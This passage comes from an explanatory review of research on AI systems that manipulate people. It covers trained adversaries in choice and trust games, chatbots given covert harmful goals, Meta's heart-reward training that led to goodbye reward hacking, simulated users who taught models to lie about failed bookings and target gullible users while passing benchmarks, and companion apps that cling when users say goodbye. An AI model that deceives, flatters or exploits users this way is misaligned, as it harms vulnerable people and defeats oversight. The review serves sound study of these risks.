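The adaptive group started with fewer steps than the others, and most of its gain was catching up to them. The algorithm may have caused that gain, but people who happen to start low also tend to drift back toward the average. Among the 105 people recruited online, the adaptive group didn't improve significantly faster than the others. It had a clear advantage only among the 63 people from public clinics in San Francisco, where its steps rose by about 31%.

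### Steering people in simple games

In the health trials, the researchers and patients wanted the same thing. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) instead trained algorithms, which they call adversaries, to get people to make choices that served the algorithms' objectives.

An adversary needs far more practice than human volunteers can provide, so the researchers trained it on a substitute. They had people play a game under ordinary conditions and trained a small neural network to predict each person's next move from her earlier ones. The adversary played against this network a huge number of times and learned which moves steered it best. After this training, it played against new people. In two of the three games, the network processed each person's moves as she played, and the adversary used the network's internal state to choose its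 next move.

In the choice game, people clicked one of two squares on each of 100 turns, and some clicks earned them a cent. The adversary tried to get them to click a target square, but it had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square. The 157 people who played against it chose the target 70% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from someone with no preference.

The adversary managed this mostly through timing. It first rewarded the target repeatedly until the player settled on it, then only occasionally, saving rewards for later. It put rewards on the other square when the player was unlikely to click there, so the player never found them. It also adapted to players' habits. When players tended to return to the target after trying the other square without success, the adversary put a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

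In the button game, people had to press a key for a common symbol and hold back for a rare one. The adversary could decide only when the rare symbol appeared, and it had no information about how the individual player was doing. It placed more of the rare symbols toward the end, when people's attention had slipped. Players made an average of 11.7 errors in 350 rounds, compared with 9.5 when the symbols came at random.

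The trust game comes closest to manipulating people's feelings. In each of ten rounds, a player received 20 units of money and could send some to the adversary. The experimenters tripled whatever the player sent, and the adversary decided how much to return. An adversary rewarded for its own earnings learned to return a lot at first, especially to cautious players, then sharply less once they were sending more, and nothing in the last round.

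No one programmed this strategy of winning a person's trust and then exploiting it. It emerged because people in the earlier data sent more money after getting more back. Dezfouli and colleagues trained a second adversary on the same data but rewarded it for ending the game with equal earnings. It returned more money, and the gap between the players' earnings was smaller than with a partner that acted at random. It too made generous early payments to build trust, but it used that trust differently afterwards, entirely because of the different reward.

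Dezfouli and colleagues also avoided one obstacle to learned manipulation, the need to try a tactic on people many times. A company with logs of normal user behavior could in principle build a model of its users, train a system on that model, and deploy it with the tactics already learned. But the model has to be good. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm got a simulated human to choose the target only 58% of the time, compared with 76% for one trained against the simulated human. Real people were harder to steer than simulated ones, choosing the target 70% of the time.

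The choice game came from the Choice Engineering Competition, an academic contest. Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, invited teams to steer people toward one of the two options under the same rule of 25 rewards each. They wanted to know whether mathematical models of choice would do this better than psychological rules of thumb. Some teams submitted a fixed schedule of rewards, and others submitted an algorithm that reacted to the player's choices. The organizers tested the entries on 3,521 people.

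The designers of the winning algorithm wrote it by hand. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes how it works. At first every second click on the target earns a reward, then every third, every fourth and every fifth, before the rewards become more frequent again. If the player tries the other option, the pattern stops until she commits to the target again. The other option's rewards mostly appear while she is confirming the pattern, or at the end.

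The idea came from watching colleagues try earlier versions. According to *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the designers, the colleagues kept saying they had figured out the logic. The designers guessed that people would stay with an option for the sake of a pattern they felt they understood. They don't know whether people valued predictability, a sense of control or something else, because they never asked the players.

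Players chose the target 69.8% of the time. The algorithm's two versions beat the best fixed schedule by about 5 percentage points, though the margin of error put the gap at 3 to 8 points for one version and 2 to 7 for the other. Since an even split is 50%, a fixed schedule that didn't react to the player could achieve about three quarters of the winner's effect.

The steering cost players a little money. Those who faced the winning algorithm earned about 25 cents in rewards, no more than they would have by clicking at random and less than players who faced most other entries. Players who divided their clicks more evenly earned more.

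The organizers' paper, *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025), seems to contradict this result by reporting that designs based on quantitative models were the most successful. That comparison was probably among fixed schedules, where the winning algorithm didn't compete. If so, the best fixed schedule came from a mathematical model, but the best algorithm overall was still the one based on a hunch about human nature.

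Dezfouli and colleagues' trained adversary got 70% in the same game, almost the same as the algorithm written by hand from that hunch, although the players were different. Machine learning may matter less for how far a system can push people than for how easily someone can build it, because training an adversary requires no insight into psychology.

In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues fitted very small neural networks to people's moves in a choice game and a button game like these, and classed 36% of the players as resistant to an adversary. Patterns in players' choices before the steering began predicted how susceptible they would be (a correlation of −0.60). A system could therefore use ordinary behavior to find who is easiest to steer.

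It is unclear how much of this carries over to real decisions, because nobody has a reason to prefer one square to another and the stakes were a few cents. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of nudges, subtle changes in how a choice is presented, which found almost no average effect after correcting for unpublished failures (d = 0.04). Their own effect was much larger (d = 1.16). People are probably much easier to steer when they don't care about the choice.

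### Advisers with a hidden goal

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues had 233 people discuss problems involving money or friendships with chatbots based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Each participant read about an imaginary person's problem, rated four possible solutions, talked to a chatbot for at least ten turns, and then rated the solutions again.

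Half of the problems were about choosing a product to buy, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss drug. In each, one option suited the buyer, and the others were a probable scam, a product that was too expensive, and a cheap offer with a costly subscription. The other half were emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. In each of these, one option was to deal with the problem actively, and the others were to withdraw, vent, or blame oneself.

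A neutral chatbot was instructed to help the participant. A manipulative one was instructed to steer the participant covertly toward a particular harmful option. Its prompt set a reward of 100 points if the participant chose that option, 50 for another harmful option, and none for the best one. A third chatbot had the same goal and a list of established manipulation tactics. All three had the participant's personality test scores.

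The points were only words in the chatbots' instructions, not a training reward. Sabour and colleagues did not train the chatbots on participants' decisions, and the chatbots did not get better at manipulation during the experiment. The researchers assigned the goal, and the model already had the skills to pursue it.

In the emotional problems, participants switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases after talking to the manipulative chatbot and in 12.8% after talking to the neutral one. For purchases, the rates were 62.3% and 35.8% in the abstract, but 61.4% and 28.3% in the main text. Giving the chatbot a manipulative goal was enough to make people switch more often, and adding the list of tactics made no difference.

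The chatbot with the list tried to make people feel good far more often than it tried to make them feel guilty. In the emotional problems, 45.8% of its replies used what the researchers call pleasure induction, and 5.1% used guilt trips. In the purchases, the figures were 29.8% and 2.4%, and the chatbot more often diverted attention or offered justifications. It also made up information in 3.9% of its replies about purchases.

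Most participants found the manipulative chatbots helpful. Among those discussing purchases, 13.2% of people using the manipulative chatbot mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked about one, compared with 28.9% when the chatbot also had the list of tactics. The list made the manipulation easier to notice but no more effective. Among participants discussing emotional problems, fewer than 10% mentioned any such signs, and the difference from the neutral chatbot could be due to chance.

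The experiment doesn't show how much of the effect required manipulation. The neutral chatbot wasn't trying to promote any of the harmful options, so some of the effect may have come from promoting them at all, rather than from doing so covertly. A chatbot that openly recommended the expensive fitness tracker and gave honest reasons might also have changed some minds. The problems were imaginary too, and people may defer to a chatbot more easily when the money or friendship at stake isn't their own.

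### Where the tactics came from

These systems differ in whether they acted on people's emotions, whether what they told people was true, and whether they learned their tactics from a reward.

| System | Emotional lever | Truth of what it told people | Source of the tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking app (Yom-Tov and colleagues) | Praise, criticism and comparison with others | Sometimes false | People wrote the messages, and the algorithm learned when to send them |
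| DIAMANTE | Some praise and encouragement, but mostly facts and suggestions | True if the phone counted correctly | People wrote the texts, and the algorithm learned which to send |
| Trained adversary in the choice game (Dezfouli and colleagues) | None needed | It made no statements, but its timing misled people | Learned from a reward |
| Trained adversary in the trust game (Dezfouli and colleagues) | Trust | It made no statements, but its early generosity misled people | Learned from a reward |
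| Winning entry in the competition (Shani-Narkiss and colleagues) | Perhaps the satisfaction of following a pattern | The pattern was real but not worth following | Written by hand |
| Manipulative chatbots (Sabour and colleagues) | Mostly pleasure, sometimes guilt | Sometimes false | The goal was assigned, and the model already had the skills |

None of these systems learned from a reward to invent a false emotional appeal. The walking app's sentence about the group came closest to such an appeal, but a person wrote it. Among the learned behaviors, that of the adversary in the trust game came closest. It looks a lot like a con artist's, even though the adversary could only return money or keep it.

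## What chatbots learn from users' reactions

Unlike the walking apps and the adversary in the trust game, a chatbot can write flattery, reassurance or a lie to fit the person it is talking to. Companies already record how people react to chatbots' replies. The best-documented attempts to use these reactions as a reward are a live test at Meta, an experiment with simulated users, and a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew within days.

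### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, but only about one reply in a thousand gets one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot to get more hearts.

Hearts were chosen partly because users who gave them tended to come back. If the share of replies a new user gave hearts to on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that she was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For the same difference in thumbs-ups, the odds were 5% higher. This doesn't show that earning hearts makes people return, since someone who already likes the chatbot will probably both give hearts and come back.

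The researchers collected a million replies from real conversations, including extra replies with hearts so that a tenth of the total had one. They trained a reward model to predict from the conversation whether the user would give a reply a heart. To check the model, they compared ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained to get hearts. The reward model's average score for each version correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests.

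They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on hearts. All three also had rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3). The model wrote four replies to each prompt, and training moved it toward the one that scored best. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the original model.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts in the live test | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
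|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on expert annotators' judgments. Safety scores also fell, by about the same amount in both versions trained to get hearts.

Each version answered at least a million prompts in the live test. Hearts are so rare that a 28% gain means about 280 more hearts per million replies. A 9.7% gain means about 97 more, with a margin of error from 7 to 187. Han and colleagues calculated these margins as if the prompts were independent. But one person can send many prompts, and some people presumably give hearts much more freely than others, so the true margins are probably wider. The smaller gain could therefore be due to chance, though that is much less likely for the larger one.

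The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while its replies stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people were already giving the most hearts.

The versions trained to get hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the one with the highest weight said "bye" four times as often. People often end a pleasant conversation by giving a heart, and in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one as the average reply. The hearts may have been for the conversation as a whole, but the reward model learned to score farewells higher, so the chatbot could easily raise its score by saying goodbye, whether or not the conversation was over. In one example, it answered a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. In another, a user typed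 gibberish several times and got a farewell each time.

A goodbye without a question gives people little to respond to, so this habit presumably cut some conversations short. Training didn't discourage that, because the reward model scored one reply at a time. Ending a conversation therefore carried no penalty, even though every further reply would have been another chance to earn a heart.

Scoring whole conversations may not be enough to prevent such exploits. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), researchers trained a chatbot on conversations with simulated users and rewarded it for the average score of its replies. It still gamed the reward model, for example by asking several questions in one reply. Meta's chatbot learned nearly the opposite, which suggests that the exploit depends on the particular reward model's quirks.

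The goodbyes are a clear case of reward hacking because they exploit a flaw in the reward model. Calling them manipulation would be a stretch, since if anything they make the chatbot easier to leave. The cheerful tone is closer to manipulation because it presumably works through people's feelings, though many users would probably endorse it. A more serious problem is that the reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones and sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. Training on hearts alone would have done little to reward the chatbot for telling people anything unwelcome.

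### Rewards for continuing a conversation

Another team at Meta trained chatbots explicitly for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. The team also trained models to predict users' reactions, including whether a user would write back within ten minutes. It found these reactions too noisy to be the main reward. It used only the predictions of thumbs-ups and continued conversation, and only to select example replies for the next version to imitate.

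In week-long live tests, seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in what the team calls breadth and 19.4% in what it calls depth. Like Kleinberg and colleagues' session lengths, these numbers don't measure whether the characters became better company or just harder to leave, and a week is too short for slow effects to appear.

Chat logs suggest what a chatbot might learn to do if it were rewarded for keeping conversations going. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines conversations of heavy chatbot users, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. After the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience, the rest was more than 50% longer. These are correlations,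 and people who are already attached to a chatbot probably invite such messages. But a reward model trained on these logs could still learn the correlations, just as Meta's reward model learned to associate goodbyes with heart reactions.

Developers can also write an emotional goal directly into a chatbot's reward. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive*, trained a chatbot to negotiate prices for Fliggy, Alibaba's travel agency. Part of its reward was another model's score for qualities such as "emotional value", and fixed rules checked its figures and guarded against overpromising. In a live test with 9,653 conversations, its reply rate was 12 percentage points higher than that of a more conventional dialogue system, and its task completion rate was 6 points higher. The two systems differed in many ways, so the test doesn't show how much the emotional part of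 the reward contributed.

### Training on simulated users who reward harm

A chatbot can treat a few users badly without it showing in an average over millions. Training a chatbot on vulnerable people to study this would raise ethical problems, so in 2024 Williams and Carroll used simulated users.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked with simulated users in thousands of situations, and another language model estimated how each user would react. The researchers labeled the conversations with the best estimated reactions thumbs-up and those with the worst thumbs-down. They trained the model to make replies like those in the thumbs-up conversations more likely and those in the thumbs-down conversations less likely, then repeated the process with the new model until the reactions stopped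 improving. Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, can learn from single replies labeled good or bad. This suits thumbs-up data because users rarely compare two replies. The model could discover new tactics only through random variation in what it wrote.

| Setting | The user's situation | What got a good reaction | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants support for a harmful urge, such as drug use or violence | Encouragement | To encourage the urge, sometimes with advice on how to act on it |
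| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the chatbot's booking tool fails | Not hearing about the error | To lie that the booking succeeded, raise doubts about the trip, or carry on as if nothing had gone wrong |
| Advice | Is considering something harmful for the first time, such as smoking | Doing it, because the simulated user then has a good experience | To leave out the risks and nudge the user toward doing it |
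| Politics | Asks about a political topic | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Before this training, the model rarely did anything harmful, though it already tended to agree with users' political views. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behavior.

The booking results come closest to learned manipulation in the sense used here. The chatbot would ask, for instance, whether the user really wanted to visit New York in this weather. The question raises a doubt to hide a failure, and few people would endorse it if they knew. Training strengthened this tactic, which nobody had written for the model, because it avoided bad reactions.

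In a second version of the therapy setting, only some users were gameable. Their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions suggested that they made their own decisions. The model learned to single out gameable users even when they were only 2% of the population, because telling the two groups apart was the only way to get the highest reward. Encouraging everyone's harmful urges would get bad reactions from most users, and encouraging nobody's would miss out on good reactions from the gameable ones.

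Williams and Carroll got the same result without telling the model that anyone was gullible, so the result didn't depend on descriptions that labeled these users as gullible. The model still needed some way to tell the groups apart, which real conversations may or may not provide.

The researchers tested the trained models on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language. The scores often barely differed from the original model's, and when 2% of users were gameable, they didn't differ at all. General benchmarks presumably contain few messages like those from a gullible person who wants encouragement to take drugs, so a model that behaves badly only with such people can pass.

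Williams and Carroll also let a trained model write out its reasoning privately before it replied, which it had not done during training. It almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, sometimes by misreading her situation. It often reasoned that deceiving her was in her interest, and only rarely gave a harmful motive without appealing to her well-being. Someone who read the reasoning to look for bad intentions would therefore mostly have found expressions of care. The researchers call these justifications motivated reasoning, but they don't conclude that the model intended to manipulate anyone, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply.

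The researchers then tried to prevent the harm by adding examples of safe behavior to each round of training. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, the model in the therapy setting remained nearly as harmful, but its benchmark scores improved, which made it look safer.

The researchers also used a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried several versions of this filter, and none was best in every setting. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught much of the harmful behavior, but the chatbot learned to be harmful from the borderline conversations that got through. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings and talked people out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

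Williams and Carroll also tried horizons of up to ten steps. They did not see significantly more harmful behavior than with one or two steps, but the training was unstable. Their experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether a better method would produce slower kinds of manipulation.

### What later experiments found

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted the therapy, advice and politics settings and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were gameable. The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated these users than the others.

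Larger models exploited gameable users less in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation) but more in the advice (0.81) and politics (0.72) settings. By varying features of the settings, Eshuijs and colleagues traced the reversal to differences such as the chatbot's role and how it could recognize a gameable user. The description in the therapy setting stated that the user was easily persuaded, while in the other settings the model had to infer this from the user's writing, which larger models can presumably do better. Larger models in the therapy setting also earned high rewards with replies that encouraged much less harm. These correlations come from only 11 models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, so they are a poor basis for predicting how today's much larger models would behave.

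The training method may also affect whether manipulation emerges. According to Eshuijs and colleagues, the original experiment sampled 160 conversations per round and trained on the ten best and ten worst, so a single unusual reply could be reinforced if it scored well. Their own method compared five replies to the same message, so a harmful tactic had to appear fairly regularly before training could strengthen it. They argue that this makes a model's earlier safety training more likely to remain effective. Williams and Carroll had expected manipulation to emerge with any training method, because the faulty reactions cause it. Both views can be right, since a cautious method can delay a model from discovering a tactic without removing the reward for it.

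The later experiments confirmed that most standard benchmarks do not predict which models will learn to exploit people. The clearest exception was a sycophancy benchmark in the advice setting, where models that had scored as less sycophantic also did less harm.

### How well simulated users represent people

Williams and Carroll designed their gameable simulated users to reward harm, which real people may seldom do. Simulated users may also talk so differently from real people that a model learns different things from them than it would from real people.

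*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on both points. In the first stage, 1,500 people rated the replies of various chatbots in 2023. The researchers used these ratings to train two versions of a small Llama model, one trained on everyone's ratings together and one that also adapted to each person. Two years later, 530 of the same people, from 52 countries, talked with both versions, the unmodified model, and a version whose prompt included information about them. They didn't know which was which.

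People preferred the versions trained on ratings, which had 1.6 to 1.7 times the unmodified model's odds of coming first. Another language model scored these versions' replies 0.50 points higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale, and 0.63 points higher for relationship-seeking, which means acting like a friend and claiming shared experiences. With other traits and length held constant, people's ratings were 2.25 points higher out of 100 for each extra point of sycophancy, and 1.11 points higher for each extra point of relationship-seeking.

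Ordinary people's ratings push a chatbot toward flattery and friendship, but not very hard. An extra point for specific, tailored content was worth 4.88, more than twice as much as a point of sycophancy. The averages show no sign that people reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use, but they would hide a small group who do.

Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. It ranked the four versions in the same overall order but was much worse at predicting individuals. It named a participant's favorite 32% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing and 69% for the participant's own ratings. It also chose the version listed first in 45% of cases and the one listed last in only 7%.

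The simulated users were much more eager than real ones, averaging 3.4 for sycophancy toward the chatbot and 4.4 for relationship-seeking on ten-point scales, compared with 1.2 and 2.2 for real people. Users this eager may be easier to please than real ones. If so, experiments like Williams and Carroll's would exaggerate how easily manipulation wins positive feedback.

Simulations can also miss dangers, such as a kind of mutual escalation that occurs with real people. In real conversations, when either the user or the chatbot became more sycophantic, the other tended to become more so in the next message. In simulated conversations, the chatbot became less sycophantic after the user became more so.

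*PRISM-X* tested simple role-play by one older model, and its simulated users imitated ordinary participants, not especially vulnerable ones. Its results therefore cast more doubt on rates estimated from simulations than on the central finding of the 2024 experiment. That experiment found that training can teach a model to target a small group of users if those users reward harmful replies and the model can recognize them.

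Some evidence also comes from real raters. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied models trained on human ratings of answers to factual and programming questions. According to Williams and Carroll, the training led models to mislead raters into approving wrong answers. They think this probably understates what could happen with users, because a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge it and so can't target that person's weaknesses. They seem right about targeting. But a rater who approves a faulty program has made a mistake, while the simulated users in the therapy setting rewarded exactly the encouragement they wanted, so this evidence doesn't establish that training will exploit users' desires.

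### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By April 27, the company had recognized the problem and changed the model's instructions to reduce it. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

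OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, including rewards for correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The GPT-4o update added a reward based on thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, along with changes to how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Meta's results show how this can happen, since the version with the highest weight on hearts scored 16% lower on helpfulness. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI likewise blamed too much focus on users' short-term reactions.

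The update's scores on OpenAI's standard evaluations were generally good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but the launch process had no test for sycophancy. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval, and it relied on the users' approval.

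The trial with users was poorly suited to catching this problem. OpenAI's measures in such trials include thumbs-ups, which the new version had been trained to get. If a model wins approval by flattering people, the flattery will also raise its score on that measure. Meta's heart predictor has the same weakness when developers use it both to train a chatbot and to decide whether to release that chatbot, although Han and colleagues recommend combining the predictor with other checks.

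OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process and let problems with a model's behavior block a release even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates. None of these changes removes thumbs-ups from the reward.

This is the most prominent case in which a company has linked users' reactions to harmful emotional behavior in a widely used chatbot. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, had changed several things at once, and reported no comparison of the update with and without the new reward. The explanation is plausible mainly because it fits the results from Meta and *PRISM-X*.

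### How much sycophancy comes from ratings

*Don't Blame The Preferences* found that three families of open models were already about as sycophantic after learning to imitate example conversations as they were at the end of training. Researchers have often blamed sycophancy on a later stage, which trains models on people's preferences between replies. The paper compared versions that the developers released after each stage. Across three benchmarks, the models' sycophancy scores after imitation training were at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

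One benchmark measures social sycophancy, such as validating people's feelings, avoiding direct advice and accepting a doubtful premise. Models that had only learned to predict text scored between 41% and 53%. After training to imitate example conversations, they scored between 75% and 84%. Preference training then changed the scores by at most four points.

These results are evidence against preference training being the cause of most sycophancy in open models, but they don't rule out an influence from ratings. Developers often use existing chatbots to write some of the example conversations, as OpenAI says it does, so people's ratings of those chatbots may have shaped the examples. The study also didn't test a reward based on feedback from users of a popular product, like the one OpenAI added.

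*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared how agreeable people's preferred replies were with how agreeable the alternatives were, using three large datasets of ratings. The preferred reply was more agreeable more often than it was less agreeable, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, though ties were the most common result. Much of this preference was for agreement with claims where agreement was appropriate, such as true statements.

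The datasets differed most on mistaken claims about morals or relationships. In Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on replies to their own questions, the preference for agreement was 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, which researchers collected from annotators in five countries to study diverse values, it was −2.3 points. People may judge replies differently as users with a stake in the answer than as annotators. If so, training chatbots on users' thumbs-ups would be riskier than training them on annotators' ratings.

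A weak preference can have a large effect once a model trains on it. At Meta, replies with "bye" were only twice as likely to get a heart, but training made the chatbot say it four times as often. A reward model may also overgeneralize. If most of the claims in a dataset are true, people will rightly prefer replies that agree with them, and the reward model may learn to reward agreement whether or not a claim is true.

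Bhattacharjee and colleagues identified two other sources of sycophancy that need no human ratings. One is using a language model as the judge during training. They searched for values, such as empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make a judge favor sycophantic replies. A small Llama model trained with a judge told to emphasize these values agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with a judge told to play them down. The other source is personal information supplied during the conversation. Placing a profile of the user directly before the user's question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points across 14 models. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases.

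Training for a warm tone can have a similar effect. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), this training increased wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11 points when the user had stated a belief. A developer who rewards only friendliness may get sycophancy as well. This may partly explain why Meta's more cheerful chatbots scored lower on helpfulness, though needless goodbyes would also lower the score.

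Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, tested how seven models respond to a user's feelings. They took 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. First they asked each model to judge the narrator as a third party. When they then presented the same post as the user's own message, between 28% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46% (Llama 3.3) of the critical judgments disappeared. Some of this drop may be because only the first prompt explicitly asked for an evaluation.

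The effect of emotion is clearer because the researchers changed nothing else. When the instructions mentioned that the user had been feeling lonely, the models withheld critical judgments an average of 12.9 percentage points more often. The increase was 10.3 points for distress and 7.8 for joy, so much of the effect seems to come from mentioning any feeling.

When posts expressed unpopular opinions, the models mostly shifted to taking no position. If GPT-4o had disagreed with an opinion as a neutral judge, telling it that the user had been angry made it 63 points more likely to avoid the question. Li and colleagues didn't examine how the models were trained, so their experiment can't show whether the models learned this from rewards. Going easy on someone who is upset can also be tactful, but a lonely person who asks whether she treated a friend badly is less likely to hear that she did.

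## Emotional pressure in companion apps and ranked feeds

Companion apps such as Replika, Character.AI and Chai sell friendship, romance and emotional support. They earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, and tend to earn more from each when people stay longer. Social media companies also profit from the time people spend, though their feeds mostly choose among posts that people wrote. Researchers have found emotional pressure in both kinds of product, but finding out where it came from is much harder.

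### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that users said goodbye to the chatbot before leaving in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three collections, and more often in longer conversations. In Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas explains that a goodbye shows that the user is about to leave, which tempts a company that earns money from engagement to step in.

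The researchers tested six popular apps with 200 conversations each. GPT-4o wrote the user's side, so none of the 1,200 goodbyes came from a real user. After four exchanges, the researchers sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now", and two of them classified the app's reply.

In five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one of six manipulative tactics. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, a mental well-being app that operates as a public benefit corporation, never used any.

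De Freitas and colleagues then ran three experiments with more than 3,300 American adults. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4. When they sent it a goodbye, they got either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and could then leave or chat for up to ten more minutes. In the third, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

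| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the six-app test | Messages sent after the goodbye | Intention to quit the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Physical restraint ("Grabs you by the arm") | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond ("I didn't even get an answer!") | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
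| Premature exit ("You're leaving already?") | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect ("Please don't leave, I need you!") | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used several tactics. The paper's best-known figure, a 14-fold increase in engagement, comes from the fear-of-missing-out message. People who got it sent another 3.60 messages on average and stayed for 98 seconds, compared with 0.23 messages and 16 seconds after a friendly farewell. The ratio is so large partly because people rarely wrote again after a friendly farewell.

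Some of the extra engagement came from people trying to leave, since a company that counts messages would record a second goodbye as engagement. The researchers read 250 conversations in which someone had answered a manipulative reply. Three quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely, some of them reassuring the chatbot.

Curiosity and anger best explained why people kept writing. Curiosity accounted for part of the effect of the fear-of-missing-out message on time, messages and words. Anger led people to write more after each of the five manipulative replies but not to stay longer, probably because they told the chatbot off and left. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effect. People rated these feelings only after the conversation, so the evidence about feelings is weaker than the evidence that the messages worked.

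The second experiment supports the conclusion about enjoyment, at least for messages that appeal to fear of missing out. Among 1,160 people, such a message raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale and left enjoyment at about 57. It worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. A newer summary of the research, Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), still names curiosity and anger as the causes, and adds that curiosity is less likely to make people stay if they suspect manipulation.

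Pleading and restraint made people much more likely to say they would quit the app, but appeals to fear of missing out did not. De Freitas says in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) that people are bad at noticing the latter tactic. That is a little overstated, because participants rated the message as more manipulative than a neutral farewell but didn't seem to mind it enough to leave. They read it only once, and it might become annoying if it came every night.

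The 37.4% figure depends on a broad view of manipulation. It includes "premature exit" replies such as "You're leaving already?", which a friend might say and plenty of users would probably approve of from a companion. Without that category, the figure would fall to roughly 25%, or slightly more if some of those replies also used another tactic.

### Where the clinging comes from

An external audit cannot show how this behavior arose. De Freitas and colleagues say it could have come from optimization of the model, developers' instructions or side effects of fine-tuning, but they do not determine which.

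The mix of tactics looks more like imitation of melodramatic fiction than successful optimization. A system trained only to keep people writing should come to prefer the fear-of-missing-out message, which worked best by far. But that tactic made up only 16% of the manipulative replies, while emotional neglect, the least effective of the five, made up 21%. The experiments tested strangers after 15 minutes, though, and pleading may work better on someone who has been attached to a companion for months.

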